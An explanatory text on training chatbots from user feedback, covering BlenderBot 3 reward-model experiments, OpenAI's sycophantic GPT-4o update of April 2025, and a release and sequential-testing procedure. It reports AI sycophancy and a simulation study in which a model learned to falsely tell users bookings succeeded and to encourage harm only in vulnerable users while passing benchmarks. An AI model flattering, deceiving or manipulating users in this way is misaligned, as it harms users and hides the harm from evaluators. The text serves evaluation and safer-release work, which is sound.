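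Filtering out unreliable users only slightly improved the reward model that Xu and colleagues trained on real feedback to BlenderBot 3. The model, which labels replies as good or bad, was 80.7% accurate when trained on 94,428 likes and dislikes from users, and 82.0% accurate after filtering. Training on about 23,000 labels from paid raters gave 88.8%. The test favoured this last version because paid raters also supplied the test's correct answers, but the gap suggests that malicious users were not the main weakness of the feedback.

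### Training on a judge's score

Few replies receive any feedback, so Xu and colleagues had the reward model label all of the bot's replies in the training data. They trained a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 to produce replies like those labeled good and made those labeled bad less likely. They then used the same reward model to score the trained bot.

This training raised the share of good replies from 83.3% to 90.4% but made the bot less safe in the most adversarial conversations. Safety hardly changed elsewhere, as measured by a separate classifier.

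| Conversations | Safe replies before training | Safe replies after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe throughout | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| Slightly adversarial | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| More adversarial | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| Most adversarial | 64.2% | 59.8% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that safety did not improve because the reward model scored replies on many things besides safety, and because some of the replies it rated as good may have been unsafe.

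In the same experiments, training directly on users' likes and dislikes, without the reward model's labels, raised the share of good replies to 85.1%. But the overlap between the bot's replies and ones written by experts fell from 16.5 to 15.2 on a 100-point scale. Overlap is a crude measure, since a good reply can use entirely different words, but it is an independent one because nobody had trained the bot to match the experts' replies.

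A judge's mistakes matter more once a chatbot has trained on the judge's verdicts. If 10% of the chatbot's replies are unsafe and the judge misses a fifth of them, the measured rate is 8%. If training then removes every kind of reply that the judge catches, the measured rate falls to 0%, although at least 2% of the replies are still unsafe.

Xu and colleagues repaired the safety problem with purpose-made examples, which trained the bot to say that the topic was sensitive and suggest another in conversations where it had replied unsafely. When they used one fixed sentence for this, 99.4% of replies in the most adversarial conversations were safe, but the share of good replies fell to 39.7% because the bot used the sentence everywhere. They then varied the wording to mention the topic and added safe conversations in which changing the subject counted as a mistake. This kept the share of good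 replies at 90.4%, and 99.6% of replies in the most adversarial conversations were safe.

That is a large improvement, but the safety classifier that measured it had also selected the unsafe replies used in training. The result shows that the bot had stopped giving replies that this classifier labels unsafe. The replay test of BlenderBot 3x could not confirm the improvement because it used only safe conversations.

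### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows the same problem in a product that had 500 million weekly users by the company's count. OpenAI described the update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the week of the rollback, and at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, dated 2 May 2025.

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write replies, scoring the replies with several reward signals, and making high-scoring replies more likely. The signals are weighted and cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

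The company has not published the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the users' signal scores them 0.4 and 0.7. If the users' signal has 15% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.62. At 45%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.62. Three changes that each moved 15% of the weight towards agreeable replies would therefore pass when tested separately, but together they would make the flattering reply score higher.

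OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. In a live split test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update given the favourable results.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that users in the split test preferred the version's replies and were more likely to come back daily, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat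 channel to discuss it.

The problem was harm that users welcome, which can't be measured by their approval. A larger split test would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the new version, and the company already knew that they liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

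The rollback did not fully solve the problem, because the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. The company did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. An older version is safe to restore only if it passes the tests that the new version failed.

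OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when split tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, it also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This may catch flattery that people tire of, but it still measures approval, and someone whose delusion a chatbot has confirmed for six months may be very satisfied with it.

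OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it still treated daily, weekly or monthly return visits as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. A return visit can also be a sign of dependence. Fortune (2026) reported that some users were protesting OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because they found the newer model cold.

### What approval training can teach

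*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a 2024 paper by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, shows in a simulation that such training can teach a model to manipulate and deceive users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. Other language models played the users and gave feedback on its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback.

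In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error but could not see the tool. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, it acted as a therapist for people who wanted approval for things like drug use or violence, and learned to encourage them.

Even when only 2% of the simulated therapy clients rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It gave everyone else appropriate advice. An average can hide this pattern. If a developer's limit for harmful conversations is 3%, a model that harms every one of these clients and nobody else will pass.

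Scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little or not at all after the training, and they didn't change for the model that targeted 2% of its clients. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. The researchers also had another model remove problematic conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model began steering users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

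These results show what approval training can produce, but not how common those outcomes are, because the simulated users gave more predictable feedback than real people would and the researchers chose settings in which they expected problems. Evaluators can still use the design, but they should test the chatbot with several kinds of user, including dependent and easily persuaded ones, and report results for each group separately.

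Later studies disagree about how much sycophancy comes from people's preferences. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices between replies. For each collection, they took the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the reply that agreed more with the user and subtracted the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less. The difference was 10.6 points in one collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and only 1.5 in the third. Much of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right, but an average over all topics would miss the cases that matter most. When a user made an invalid moral claim, the difference in Chatbot Arena rose to 23.4 points, while people in the third collection slightly preferred the reply that agreed less.

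Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models learned to imitate example answers, before they trained on preferences. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. However, many of the example answers came from commercial models that had themselves trained on preferences, and the study did not test live thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also cites a study of 17 models in which preference training amplified sycophancy.

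A developer can check her own update without settling this dispute. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among high-reward replies. Before training, she can have the current model write many replies to each of several hundred mistaken claims, then score the replies with the planned reward signals. If sycophantic replies are more common in the top-scoring tenth than in the rest, she should change the signals before training.

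### A release procedure

A developer who retrains on feedback can check each update as follows:

1. Set aside some users at random and never train on their conversations or feedback. Also set aside all conversations after a fixed date, so that the test includes topics that were not in the training data.
2. Write down the limits for each kind of harm before seeing any results, and decide who can block the release. Include the judgment of people who have used the new version for several hours.
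3. Test the complete update, even if each part has already passed separately.
4. Run both the old and the new version on a test set that never changes and on a fresh one drawn from the reserved conversations.
5. Have people rate a sample of the replies without knowing which version wrote them. Any automatic judge should have learned from different data and played no part in the training.
6. Report adversarial conversations and vulnerable users separately, each with their own limit.
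7. Release the update to a small random group first, and keep some users on the old version for several weeks.
8. Keep a complete snapshot of a version that has passed all these tests.

The two test sets in step 4 catch different problems. The unchanged set makes scores comparable over many updates and lets the developer calculate backward transfer. But she will tend to keep the changes that raise its scores, so the chatbot can gradually become good at that particular set. If the new version beats the old one by five points on the unchanged set but does no better on the fresh one, the gain is probably not real. She has to test the old version on the fresh set too, since the fresh questions may be harder or easier than the unchanged ones.

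An automatic judge that has never seen user feedback can still reward flattery if its instructions favor it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges instructed to stress values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and with judges instructed to play those values down. Training with the first kind of judge produced inappropriate agreement about 3 percentage points more often than training with the second. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

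For a learning chatbot, restoring the old weights is only part of a rollback. The faulty version may have written flattering or false notes about its users, which the old version would read once restored. The developer needs to either restore the memories from before the update or check those written since, and also restore any instructions the chatbot has rewritten. She should also keep feedback on the faulty version out of the next round of training, because it contains many thumbs up for the behaviour she is trying to remove.

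### Testing again and again

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has got worse. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance is the same whether the developer checks 20 kinds of harm in one update or one kind in 20 updates. If she knows in advance that she will run 20 tests, she can run each at the 0.25% level, which limits the overall chance to 5%.

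Repeatedly testing the same growing set of ratings also raises the chance of a false alarm. The chance rises less steeply than with separate sets of ratings, because the tests share most of their data, but 20 evenly spaced tests at the 5% level still raise it to about 25%. A developer who checks a new version every day needs a test that lets her stop at any time.

In one such method, the developer keeps a running score. Suppose the limit for inappropriate replies is 1%, and she wants to notice quickly if the rate is 2%. She starts with a score of 1 and has raters judge one randomly chosen reply from each of a series of conversations. She multiplies the score by 0.02/0.01, or 2, after each inappropriate reply, and by 0.98/0.99 after each acceptable one, which lowers it by about 1%. She raises the alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

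If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1

The score is then like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. His chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise he could make a profit on average by stopping there. The chance of a false alarm therefore stays at or below 5%, no matter how often or how long the developer checks the score. If the true rate is below 1%, the average multiplier is below 1 and false alarms are even less likely.

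After 300 replies, the score is about 0.4 if 3 were inappropriate, about 3 if 6 were, and about 27 if 9 were, which is above the threshold of 20 and raises an alarm. If the true rate is 2%, the alarm comes after about 800 replies on average. To keep the combined chance of a false alarm across 20 updates to at most 5%, the developer can raise the threshold for each update from 20 to 400. Detection then takes about twice as long, which may be too slow for a dangerous kind of harm. For that kind, she may prefer to keep the threshold at 20 and accept more false alarms.

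A score that stays below 20 doesn't prove that an update is safe, so the new version still has to pass the non-inferiority test before release. Repeated testing can make that check unreliable too. A version whose harm is exactly at the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing a test based on a 95% interval. If a developer trains 20 such versions and tests each on its own sample, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. She should therefore test the version she picks once more, on conversations she didn't use to pick it.
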